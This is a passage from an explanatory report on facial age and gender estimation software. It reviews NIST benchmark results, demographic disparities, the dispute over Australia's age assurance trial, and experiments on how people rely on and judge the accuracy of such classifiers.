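The margins of error reach five percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance, and a zero means only that no such error occurred in the sample. The large differences are too large to be due to chance. With innovatrics-001, for example, more than one in five girls born in West Africa would pass as 25, compared with almost no boys born in East Asia.

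Hanaoka and colleagues found that false positive rates were generally higher for women than for men, but the group with the highest rate varied by program. It was West African girls for two of the programs in the table, East European girls for dermalog-002, and East Asian boys for neurotechnology-001. A shop assistant who believes that "age software is worse for Black women" would therefore be wrong about some devices. Each device has to be tested to find out which groups it misclassifies most often.

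The regions, which are based on country of birth, stand in for ethnicity. Hanaoka and colleagues considered the Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale common in AI research, and rejected it. Dermatologists designed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and nobody can read it reliably from a photograph taken in unknown lighting. It also leaves out face shape and other features that software may use. Country of birth has drawbacks too. The researchers excluded countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as Britain, France and the United States, so their regional figures don't cover, for example, Black people born in Britain.

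Newer programs are narrowing some of the gaps. In results NIST presented in 2025, the mean absolute error ranged from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 for East African women. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported in February 2026 that a new program from the company ROC had the lowest mean errors so far for people from West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. By May, according to Biometric Update, average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest entries.

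Entrust's Onfido, another program in that May round, had a false negative rate of 6 per cent for women and 13 per cent for men, so it would ask adult men for proof of age about twice as often as adult women. Overestimating women's ages more than men's would produce this pattern. It would also let more underage girls through, so a low false negative rate for a group doesn't always mean the program is accurate for that group.

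Age estimators can make the same error about one person repeatedly. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself daily since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on 1,991 of the pictures. All six programs in the first round overestimated his age in nearly every photograph, often by about five years. The researchers don't know why, though they note that some people look old or young for their age. For someone like Kalina, a second check would probably repeat the mistake. A 30-year-old whose age the software always estimated as 22 would have to show proof of age every time, even if the average error for people of his age and background were small.

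### Which program is best depends on the measure

In 2024, NIST announced that no single program stood out and that a program that did well on some groups could do poorly on others. In the August 2025 results, the programs' ranking also depends on the measure used. In the table below, the mean absolute error is for ages 18 to 24, and both percentages assume a challenge age of 25.

| Program | Mean absolute error (years) | 17-year-olds who pass | Adults who must show proof |
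|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 2.2 | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| innovatrics-001 | 2.3 | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| idemia-002 | 2.6 | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| viante-000 | 5.0 | 37.3% | 3.6% |

Of the 33 programs, innovatrics-001 had the second-lowest mean absolute error but ranked eighth at keeping 17-year-olds out. The program that ranked first at keeping them out, idemia-002, tied for eighth on mean absolute error. One of the least accurate programs on both measures, viante-000, flagged the fewest adults for proof of age.

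The direction of the errors, which the mean absolute error ignores, is part of the explanation. A program that tends to guess too old passes more adults and more minors, while one that tends to guess too young passes fewer of both. A licensing officer and a customer in her twenties could therefore reasonably prefer different programs from the same results.

Fairness can be just as hard to rank. Hanaoka and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which economists developed to describe inequality of income or wealth:

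G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2M(M − 1)μ)

Here xᵢ is the error rate for group i, M is the number of groups and μ is the average of their error rates. The coefficient is 0 if every group has the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group. It measures inequality relative to the average, so a program that fails nearly everyone can score well. For 17-year-olds, hzailu-001 scored 0.13 and idemia-002 scored 0.55. Yet hzailu-001 wrongly passed between 34 and 68 per cent of the 17-year-olds in every group, while idemia-002 passed at most 7 per cent in any group. The lower score is therefore a poor reason to recommend hzailu-001 to parents, whichever group their child belongs to.

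The camera can change the order again. Travellers at the US border often look away from the webcam, and the pictures have low contrast. Jumio-000 passed 9 per cent of girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 in immigration-office photographs, but 43 per cent in border photographs. With idemia-002, the figure rose only from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. Shop cameras probably resemble the border webcam more than the immigration office's camera, though lighting, height and angle will vary between shops.

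More recent rounds have produced no overall winner. The ROC program that did well on mean error for people from West Africa ranked 25th on false positives for ages 17 to 22. In January 2026, Yoti led on mean error when NIST grouped mugshots by the number of pixels between the eyes, while Regula led on results by geography, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. In September, Singal (2026) found in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings still shifted with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that it came first in a NIST test even if a competitor's program would suit its customers better.

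### The dispute over Australia's trial

Indigenous Australians fall outside NIST's six regions, but they were among the groups in a trial commissioned by the Australian government. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, ran the trial. The government published the results in September 2025, before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect that December.

The main report, the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*, concluded that the systems performed "broadly consistently across demographic groups". It acknowledged that developers had too little training data on Indigenous people but found "no substantial difference" in outcomes for them.

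The report also said that some systems were less accurate for older adults, "non-Caucasian users and female-presenting individuals near policy thresholds", according to Reuters' *Australian report raises concerns over age-verification software ahead of teen social ban*. Accuracy was high for people over 19, but the report described the three years on either side of the age limit as a grey zone. A 16-year-old, who could legally have an account, had an 8.5 per cent chance of being estimated as under 16.

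The Guardian then analysed the trial's data and concluded that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes the disagreement. The trial's published report had compared error rates by skin tone and found no significant evidence of a systematic disparity. It had not given accuracy by demographic background, although the trial's public files contained the data to calculate it. The Guardian argued that young people from these backgrounds were more likely to pass as old enough, and older people from them were more likely to fail.

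In his reply to Biometric Update, Tony Allen, the trial's director, did not dispute the calculation. He said his team had helped the Guardian's journalists understand the data and had not reported everything that could be derived from it. A spokesperson for the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, said the tools needed continual retraining, particularly for ages 13 to 15 and for the range of ethnicities in Australia.

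Both conclusions could follow from the same data. People with similar skin tones can have very different backgrounds, so sorting by skin tone may combine a group with high error rates and one with low rates. Whether results are "broadly consistent" also depends on which measure the tester uses and how much difference they will tolerate. If the estimates for 15-year-olds had a standard deviation of two years and centred on 15 in one group and 15.8 in another, the mean absolute errors would be 1.6 and 1.7 years, which most people would call consistent. Yet the software would estimate that 31 per cent of the first group and 46 per cent of the second were 16 or over.

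The second comparison is more useful for a ban that starts at 16, and the Guardian sensibly added background to the published analysis. The report's headline was too reassuring, given its own caveat about accuracy near the threshold.

The Free Speech Union of Australia, an advocacy group, reanalysed the trial's data and reached a harsher conclusion. It argued that the trial had found no commercially viable system that met real-world requirements, and that one recommended system would treat over 40 per cent of 10-year-olds as over 16. The group calls its analysis preliminary, and its verdict on viability depends on what it thinks a system must achieve. Other researchers can check the more specific figure for 10-year-olds against the trial's public data, which Allen said the trial released partly to encourage such analysis.

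## Do people rely more on an age or gender estimate when it is better?

Lay people guess ages better when a reasonably accurate program advises them, but they often follow its advice even when it is wrong. Three experiments test this directly, all with age estimates. Experiments that offer lay people a gender label as advice are hard to find, so any conclusion about how people use gender classifiers is largely inference. The closest comparable studies are of face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person.

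### How well people judge age and gender unaided

How much someone should rely on an estimate depends on how accurate they would be without it. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, compared 30 students in Israel with 21 programs, including Amazon's Rekognition, on photographs of white adults aged 20 to 80. Averaged over types of face, the students' guesses were off by about 6.2 years and the programs' by about 6.6, and the most accurate performer was a student.

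The students and the programs both tended to overestimate the ages of people under 40 and underestimate the ages of people over 60, and both did worse on smiling faces. A smile added 1.1 years to the students' estimates of young adults and 2.4 years to the programs'. When a shop assistant and a device both overestimate a smiling customer's age, their agreement will seem to confirm a wrong answer. People may not know that they make this mistake. Ganel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which participants rated smiling faces as older but believed they had rated them as younger.

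Software has since become more precise than the students for most age groups. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026), in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, ran ten newer models on the unsmiling faces from the same set. They measured how much the guesses for each face varied around their average, which separates imprecision from a general tendency to guess too old or too young. The models' guesses varied less than the students' for people in their twenties, forties, fifties and sixties, but more for people in their seventies. The models still underestimated older people's ages by more than the students did.

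Accuracy varied widely between models. MiVOLO v2 missed the true age by about three years in every age group, whereas the students missed by 4.4 years for young adults and 7.1 for the oldest group. DeepFace missed by 21 years on average for the oldest group.

People find it easier to judge which of two faces is older than to estimate either person's age. In *Quantifying Facial Age by Posterior of Age Comparisons* (2017), 30 volunteers were fairly poor at guessing exact ages, but picked the older of two faces 85 per cent of the time when the gap was five years and over 95 per cent when it was more than ten. Users would therefore probably notice an error of 15 years but not one of three, although a three-year error could put a 17-year-old on the wrong side of an age limit.

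Gender differs from age because most adults can recognise another adult's gender in a clear photograph with few mistakes. Suppose a person gets 98 per cent of faces right, a gender classifier gets 93 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about roughly 9 faces in 100, and the person will be right in nearly four-fifths of those cases. This person should usually overrule the gender classifier but defer to a good age estimator. Findings about reliance on age estimates may therefore not apply to gender labels.

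### The main experiment on guessing ages

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomised trial with 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant guessed the ages of about ten people from photographs, and the best guessers earned double. Some saw only the photograph, and others also saw a model's estimate before they guessed.

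The researchers chose photographs spread evenly across ages. Half were images on which the model had come closer to the true age than earlier human guessers, and half were images on which the humans had come closer. This gave them many cases where person and model were likely to disagree, which is where reliance makes a difference. Because of this selection, the trial's error figures don't describe everyday performance. The model's mean absolute error was 5.2 years on an ordinary test but 8.5 years in the trial, because the even spread included many older faces, on which it made larger mistakes.

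Some participants also saw a visual explanation, a coloured map of the parts of the photograph that had supposedly influenced the estimate most. The estimate always came from the same model, but there were three kinds of map. The sound maps came from that model and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. The misleading maps came from a different model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds the researchers had brightened or darkened according to the person's age, so they often marked the wall behind the person. The random maps marked patches near the edge of the picture, regardless of what it showed.

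| Condition | Mean absolute error (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person without the estimate | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Model without a person | 8.5 | 8.3 to 8.7 |
| Person shown the estimate | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Estimate and sound explanation | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Estimate and misleading explanation | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Estimate and random explanation | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |
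| Estimate shown after a first guess | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.0 |

Seeing the estimate reduced people's error by 1.6 years on average, or 1.8 after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and between photographs. None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than the estimate alone did.

People who saw the model's estimate were about as accurate as the model, but combining their guesses with its estimates could have been more accurate. Chu and colleagues combined the two using a decision tree, a simple set of learned if-then rules, and its error was 7.1 years. The same method brought no improvement in another condition, so it is uncertain how much accuracy could have improved.

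Half of the 75 most accurate participants said they had started from the model's estimate or adjusted their own guess towards it. About one in ten said they had ignored it.

### Where the estimate helped and where it hurt

An average improvement of 1.6 years could include many cases in which the estimate made people's guesses worse. To look for them, Chu and colleagues classified the guesses and the estimates as accurate or inaccurate by comparing their errors with 8.65 years, the average error of all guesses and estimates. The table shows how the error of people who saw the plain estimate differed from that of people who guessed alone. A minus sign means the estimate helped.

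| | Model accurate | Model inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Person accurate | −0.3 years | +1.1 years |
| Person inaccurate | −2.3 years | −2.0 years |

Seeing the model's estimate made the error significantly larger when the person was accurate and the model was not, but it generally helped when the person was inaccurate. In these latter cases, the improvement of 2.3 years was not statistically significant, though seven other conditions that included an estimate showed significant improvements of 2.5 to 4.5 years.

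The sorting is flawed, though, because in most conditions participants guessed only after seeing the estimate, so it had already influenced the guesses that the researchers sorted. For example, someone who would have guessed 22 for a 20-year-old might see an estimate of 40 and answer 33. That answer is 13 years off, so the person would be counted as inaccurate, even though their guess would have been accurate without the estimate. The "accurate person" row therefore leaves out the people whom bad estimates misled most, and the true harm is probably greater than 1.1 years.

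Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance in years between the participant's guess and the model's estimate, where a smaller distance meant more trust. They expected faulty explanations to reduce trust. The misleading and random maps each increased the distance by about half a year compared with the plain estimate, from a baseline of 3.7 years, but neither change was significant. The faulty maps also did not significantly lower trust when the estimate was inaccurate.

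That does not show that faulty explanations have no effect. The results are compatible with random maps moving people's answers up to a year and a half further from the estimate, which would be a large change. When the estimate was inaccurate, the random maps increased the distance by between 1.0 and 1.4 years, which is a change in the desired direction. But participants didn't object much to the faulty maps, rating how clear and reasonable they seemed at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for the sound ones. One participant noticed that the model had located the face poorly but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct".

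The researchers suspected that the description of the model's performance might have reassured people, so they added two conditions that showed the faulty maps without it. Hiding the description made no significant difference. The average error was 8.2 years with misleading maps and 8.0 with random ones, slightly lower than with the description. Where both person and model were inaccurate, people without the description seemed to trust the model a little more, and Chu and colleagues wonder whether the description had drawn attention to the model's fallibility. No condition gave a different accuracy figure, or hid the description from people who saw only the plain estimate, so the trial can't show whether people would trust a model more if they were told it was better.

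### Does this show poor resolution?

Distance from the estimate is a poor way to test whether trust has low resolution from case to case, meaning that people stay about as close to bad estimates as to good ones. The trial's results are consistent with low resolution, but they are not strong evidence for it.

Suppose a participant guesses that a 30-year-old is 32, and always moves halfway to the model's estimate. If the estimate is 30, they answer 31, one year from the estimate. If the estimate is 50, they answer 41, nine years from it. The trial's measure would count the second answer as showing much lower trust, even though the participant gave both estimates the same weight. Distance grows when an estimate is bad even if the user doesn't notice, so comparing good and bad estimates this way would make people look more discerning than they are.

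Chu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing different conditions on similar photographs, but their comparisons test whether an explanation changes trust, not whether accuracy does. A better measure would be how far people move from their first guess toward the AI's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two. The researchers recorded a first guess in only one condition, where people saw the estimate afterward, and they reported those people's accuracy but not how far they moved.

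The trial also provides little evidence on whether people rely more on a better model, because every estimate came from the same one. Chu and colleagues trained a weaker model, with an error of 6.9 years on the ordinary test instead of 5.2, but showed participants only its explanations, not its estimates. Showing half of the participants the weaker model's estimates would have tested directly whether people rely less on a worse model.

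NIST's tests show that age estimators have improved since 2020, so staying close to the estimate now does less harm on average. But the occasional large error would be no easier to spot, and users who had grown used to good estimates might be less inclined to look for one.

### Judging whether someone is over 21

Two later experiments gave people a task much closer to a shop assistant's age check. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 Americans photographs of 160 people and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. The people shown were aged 16 to 19 or 23 to 26, and the researchers had removed the easiest and hardest photographs. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw a program's estimate of this likelihood, as a percentage. They knew that the program was better than the average human but worse than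 the best, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

On those faces, 65.5 per cent of the answers people gave without help were on the correct side of 50 per cent. Seeing the program's estimate raised that share by 6.9 percentage points, but 68 per cent of the people who saw the estimate did worse than they would have by following it every time.

The online appendix by Caplin and colleagues separates the faces that the program got right from those it got wrong. The last column below, roughly calculated from their figures, gives the share of people's wrong answers that became right when the program was correct, and the share of their right answers that became wrong when it was incorrect.

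| The program was | Correct without help | Correct with help | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 70% | 84% | 45% |
| wrong | 53% | 36% | 33% |

People gave way somewhat less often when the program was wrong, but the figure in the bottom right-hand corner would be close to zero if they could reliably spot bad advice. The results are closer to what we would expect if people had no idea when the program was wrong, in which case the two shares would probably be about equal. People may have given way less often without noticing the mistakes themselves. The program's percentages were calibrated, so those shown with its wrong answers would usually have been nearer to 50 per cent, and a display of 55 per cent is less persuasive than one of 95 per cent.

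People with a more realistic view of their own ability benefited more from the program than equally able people with a less realistic view. About four in five participants were overconfident when they worked alone, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by nearly 11 points. More confident participants gained less when the program was right, presumably because they overrode it. This agrees with Lee and See's view that reliance depends on confidence in oneself as well as trust in the machine.

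Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, used the same 160 photographs and underlying model with 377 new participants, but recorded each person's belief before and after the advice. The advice was either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", with no indication of the program's confidence, and it was correct for 76 per cent of the faces.

Participants left their first answer unchanged 79 per cent of the time. They changed it mainly because the advice contradicted something they had been sure of. People who were almost certain that a face was under 21 on average gave it a 2.5 per cent chance of being older, and raised that to 32 per cent after seeing the program's contrary estimate. Participants' accuracy rose from 62 to 66 per cent, well below what they would have scored by copying the program.

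People changed their answers in nearly the same way whether the advice was right or wrong. Because Kovach and colleagues knew each person's initial answer, this is better evidence than the distances in the 2020 trial that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong in individual cases. It also shows that people can benefit from advice without this ability, since a program that is right more often than its users will improve their answers on average even if they respond the same way when it is wrong.

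Half of the participants learned at the start that the program was right about 76 per cent of the time. Afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at 68 per cent on average, and the other half estimated 67 per cent, so both groups underestimated its accuracy by 8 or 9 points. The information reduced the average error of individual estimates from 18 points to 14, but Kovach and colleagues found that it barely changed how people used the program's advice.

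Both groups of participants also wrongly thought the program's "Over 21" advice was more reliable than its "Under 21" advice. "Over 21" was right 73 per cent of the time and "Under 21" 80 per cent. The informed group saw that the program recognised 83 per cent of people over 21 but only 70 per cent of those under 21, and may have mistaken these rates for the reliability of each recommendation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the uninformed group held the same belief without seeing the rates. A shop assistant who shared it would give too little weight to "Under 21" warnings, which matter most for keeping a licence.

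### Comparing better and worse systems

None of the three age experiments varied the quality of the estimates, so evidence on whether people rely more on a better system must come from other tasks. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people tried to spot computer-generated faces with help from a program that was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. They agreed with the better program more often, even when the researchers had falsely described it as 60 per cent accurate. The paper concludes that people can recognise how well a model performs, regardless of what they are told about its accuracy.

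Some of that difference would appear even if people had ignored the program, because anyone who does better than chance will agree more often with a more accurate program. If the person's mistakes and the program's were independent, someone who is right 60 per cent of the time unaided would agree with a 60 per cent accurate program on 52 per cent of faces, and with a 90 per cent accurate one on 58 per cent. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that people rely more on a better program.

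Face-matching studies usually use a single, very accurate system, and people who see its decisions are seldom as accurate as the system alone. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) correctly told 129 participants that a simulated system was right for 92.3 per cent of pairs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the system's decision and answered again. Their overall accuracy improved but stayed below the system's, and it fell on the pairs that the system got wrong. Hua and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the system made no mistakes and people were still less accurate than it was.

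The advice helped most when the faces disappeared after two seconds, which left people less able to judge for themselves. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people moved further towards an algorithm's decision when surgical masks covered the faces. In both cases people were responding to their own difficulty. That is sensible when the system is good, but they would also rely more on a bad system if they didn't know it was bad. For example, a shop assistant with a long queue and a customer in a hood may rely more on an age estimator, even though the hood also obstructs its camera's view.

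Trust does seem to matter for how much people gain. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, reanalysed data from 101 people who had used a system that was 97.6 per cent accurate. Those who said afterwards that they would choose a computer's help again had improved by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for those who would prefer another person's help. Doing well with the system could have caused that preference, so the researchers ran a new experiment with 160 people and asked about trust beforehand as well. People who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, again gained more. The system was far more accurate than they were, so almost any increase in reliance would have helped, and the same people would presumably have lost the most from a poor system.

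How much people say they trust a source can also differ from how much they rely on it. Participants in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* said they distrusted human identification more than computer identification, but a label of "same" or "different" swayed their judgments equally whether they thought it came from a person or a computer.

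## How do people judge accuracy when they do not know the right answer?

People who never learn the right answer can still judge a classifier's accuracy by an accuracy figure they are given, by how often its answers match their own, or by the mistakes they think they have seen. The main experiments on these cues used speed-dating predictions, short product descriptions, and images that might contain a threat or a face. None involved guessing gender or age, so applying the results to gender and age classifiers is an inference.

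### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

A model's stated accuracy affects how much people rely on it, but less so once they have seen how it performs. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people in the United States to predict, for 40 real speed dates, whether one person wanted to see the other again. Participants answered, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some had no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time in an earlier test.

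After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 per cent. Before that, people who had read that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read 60 or 70 per cent or no figure. The stated accuracy explained about 6 per cent of the variation in switching before participants saw the scores and 1.4 per cent afterwards.

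This may help to explain why, in the experiment on judging whether someone is over 21, telling people that the program was right about 76 per cent of the time barely changed how they used it. In the dating experiment, telling people the accuracy was 70 per cent had about as much effect as giving no figure. A shop assistant who hears that a device is 95 per cent accurate might well respond more strongly, whether or not the figure holds for the shop's customers.

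In another experiment, Yin and colleagues showed 1,042 people a model that scored 55, 80 or 100 per cent on the first 20 dates, then made the same predictions on the rest whatever its score. People switched to its answers more often after seeing a higher score, whether its stated accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent. This is stronger evidence that reliance follows accuracy than the agreement rates in the experiment on computer-generated faces.

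But participants were responding to an accuracy score on a screen and did not need to spot mistakes themselves. A shop assistant using an age estimator sees no such score. Neither does someone using a gender classifier, but they usually believe they can see the right answer, so they could keep a rough mental count of its mistakes.

The screen also showed participants their own scores. Afterwards, participants in every group switched to the model's answer more often on average, even those who had read that it was 95 per cent accurate and then saw it score 80 per cent. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model, and Yin and colleagues think people compared its score with their own. A shop assistant who never learns how often they misjudge ages can't make that comparison.

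Even a true score can mislead if it covers only a few cases. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time will get 14 or fewer right in about one in five sets of 20 cases, and a new user could easily mistake that result for its normal performance.

### Agreement with one's own judgement

Users who don't know a classifier's accuracy score can still notice how often it gives the answer they would have given. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people treat this agreement as a sign of accuracy. Their 301 participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Lu and Yin chose the first 20 dates from those on which most people in a pilot study had confidently given the same answer. That answer was right for 14 of the dates and wrong for six, so they could build equally accurate models that agreed with people to different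 degrees.

The high-agreement and low-agreement models each got 14 of the 20 dates right. The high-agreement model always gave the popular answer, including the six times that answer was wrong. The low-agreement model gave the popular answer only eight times. It was right on the six dates that most people got wrong, but wrong on six that most people got right. A third model's level of agreement fell in between.

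The models then made identical predictions on ten dates about which people tended to be unsure. Participants who had used the high-agreement model switched to its answers more often than those who had used the low-agreement one, by about half a standard deviation. The trend was the same whether the model was right or wrong. The high-agreement group also rated their model as more accurate, competent and reliable. Yet the low-agreement model could have helped them more, because the high-agreement model had never corrected a common mistake.

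Agreement with the model mattered much less when people were told how accurate it had been. In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 dates that the model had been right either 50 or 80 per cent of the time. They then relied on it more when the score was higher, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect overall. People therefore seem to use agreement when they have no better information about accuracy, as is usually the case for a shop assistant using an age estimator.

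A third experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. When people had agreed with it mostly on cases they felt sure about, they relied on it less if they also felt sure when they disagreed than if they felt doubtful. When they had agreed with it mostly on doubtful cases, how sure they felt when they disagreed made no significant difference. Users feel sure about the gender of almost every face, so a disagreement over gender would probably count heavily against the classifier. They are often unsure about age, so they may give a disagreement over age little weight.

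### When the user and the classifier make the same mistakes

If a user assumes that their own answers are right, a classifier will seem to be as accurate as its rate of agreement with them. For decisions with two possible answers, that rate is

A = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c) + 2k

where p is the user's accuracy, c is the classifier's accuracy, and k is how much more often both are wrong together than they would be by chance. The value of k can change a great deal while p and c stay the same. The table shows an invented case in which a shop assistant and three devices each sort 100 customers into "under 25" and "25 or over", and all of them are right 80 times.

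| The device's mistakes | Agreement with the assistant | Assistant's 20 mistakes that the device gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Same customers as the assistant's | 100% | 0 |
| Independent of the assistant's | 68% | 16 |
| Never the same customers | 60% | 20 |

An assistant who judges a device by how often it agrees with them would think the first device perfect, although it can't correct any of their mistakes. They would have the least trust in the device that could correct them all. Lu and Yin warn that people who don't know their own biases may rely too much on models that share those biases and too little on models that would make up for them.

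Users and face classifiers share some biases, such as overestimating the ages of smiling young adults. Both also infer gender from appearance, so they may misclassify some of the same women as men.

Under the formula, if k stays the same, each extra percentage point of classifier accuracy raises agreement by 2p − 1 points. For someone who gets gender right 98 per cent of the time, that is 0.96 points, so their impression of a gender classifier would follow its accuracy closely. In the over-21 experiment, people working alone were right 65.5 per cent of the time, which gives 0.31 points. Someone who judged an age classifier by agreement on those faces would see less than a third of any change in its accuracy.

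### Obvious mistakes and mistakes nobody notices

Some mistakes are easier to catch than others. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2022), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues showed 225 people 30 sentences, each labelled as describing either a laptop or a jacket. Participants said whether they agreed with each label, and at the end estimated how many labels had been right. An easy sentence mentioned pockets and a hood. A sentence that was impossible to classify said only that the writer was going to buy a new cheap one. The researchers varied which kinds of sentence were mislabelled, with 45 people in each condition.

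| Sentences | Mistakes | True accuracy | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 8, on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| Mixed | 8, on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| Mixed | 8, on impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| Mixed | None | 100% | 82% |
| All easy | None | 100% | 95% |

Mistakes on easy sentences lowered perceived accuracy the most, perhaps because obvious errors are easier to remember. On the impossible sentences, many people accepted the label. In the group where eight of those ten labels were wrong, participants still accepted 67 per cent of them, and some said they agreed whenever they were in doubt.

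The mixed sentences allow a rough estimate of resolution if perceived accuracy is used as a stand-in for trust. Removing eight mistakes on easy sentences raised perceived accuracy from 66 to 82 per cent, a resolution of about 0.6. Removing eight mistakes on impossible sentences raised it only from 78 to 82 per cent, a resolution of about 0.15. In the second comparison, participants rated a classifier that was wrong more than a quarter of the time almost as accurate as one that made no mistakes.

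A wrong gender label on a clear photograph is probably like a mistake on an easy sentence. Older experiments on target detection support the idea that such mistakes reduce trust, since people trusted an automated aid less when it failed on targets they could easily spot themselves. Most age errors are more like mistakes on difficult or impossible sentences, since few people would notice an estimate that was off by three years. A device with only a red and a green light hides even some large errors, because it never shows the estimate.

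If a gender classifier and an age estimator had the same moderate error rate, people would therefore probably think the gender classifier less accurate than it is and the age estimator more accurate. But the faultless labels on the mixed sentences scored only 82 per cent, which suggests that people's own doubts lower their opinion of a system even when it makes no mistakes, so users might overrate a poor age estimator and underrate an excellent one. These inferences come from an experiment with text, in which participants did not know whether a person or a program had chosen the labels.

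### Serious mistakes and late mistakes

How much a single error changes people's trust can depend on how severe it is and when it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* by Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), 364 people played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. They watched a classifier label 14 images. In most groups it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and in the others it made no mistakes. The mistake was either minor or severe, as rated by an earlier group of people, and came first, last or at a random point.

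Average trust afterwards was 3.03 out of 5 in the conditions with severe mistakes and 3.27 in those with minor ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last, although the classifier was right on 13 of 14 images in both cases. One participant wrote that it "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

In an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on an aid for finding faults in a technical system, the aid's failures affected people's trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did. This fits with the idea that a mistake can outweigh a run of correct answers.

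The evidence on timing is weaker. Freel and colleagues divided their participants among 16 conditions, with about 23 people in each. They stress in the abstract that the order of outputs can matter in "low-risk" settings, but the differences between individual conditions were significant only in the military setting. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the extra effect of combining them was not significant.

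All the mistakes in this experiment were false alarms, which in a shop would mean a red light for an adult. Staff often discover those mistakes when the customer shows an identity card, but they seldom discover a green light for a 17-year-old because nobody checks. Lu and Yin describe a similar gap in college admissions, where a college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

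Staff would therefore judge the device mostly by its less serious mistakes. In NIST's results, for example, viante-000 sent far fewer adults for further proof of age than idemia-002 did, but passed far more 17-year-olds. Staff who learned customers' ages only from identity cards could easily conclude that viante-000 was more accurate.

Not knowing the right answer is less of a problem with gender classifiers, because users can compare each label with the face beside it. Someone who sees a customer take offence at a label would probably consider the label a severe mistake, even if the software had labelled the previous hundred people correctly.

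### Being asked to correct the system

Correcting a system's mistakes takes time and may make people remember them better. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 images in three rounds. A simulated system had drawn boxes to mark human faces, and it was wrong on 18 of the images. All participants said whether each result was right. Some also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and believed the system would learn from their corrections.

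The people who made corrections thought the system less accurate and trusted it less, whether its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds, fell from 90 to 70, or stayed at 80. Participants noticed whether it had improved or got worse, presumably because a box on a tree is an obvious mistake, but their final trust did not differ significantly between the three patterns. This does not fit well with the idea that late mistakes reduce trust more than early ones, since people who saw accuracy fall met most of the errors towards the end.

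The experiment couldn't separate the effect of making corrections from that of believing the system would learn. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied the two independently with 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. Neither had a significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, although the effect of corrections on estimated accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). People who had made corrections were more likely to say the system had got worse.

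According to the abstract of the 2026 follow-up, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the paper's results on faces do not fully support that claim. The follow-up is also not an independent check, because two of its four groups consist of participants from the 2020 experiment. Together, the two papers make it plausible that correcting obvious errors lowers people's opinion of a system, but the effect is probably small.

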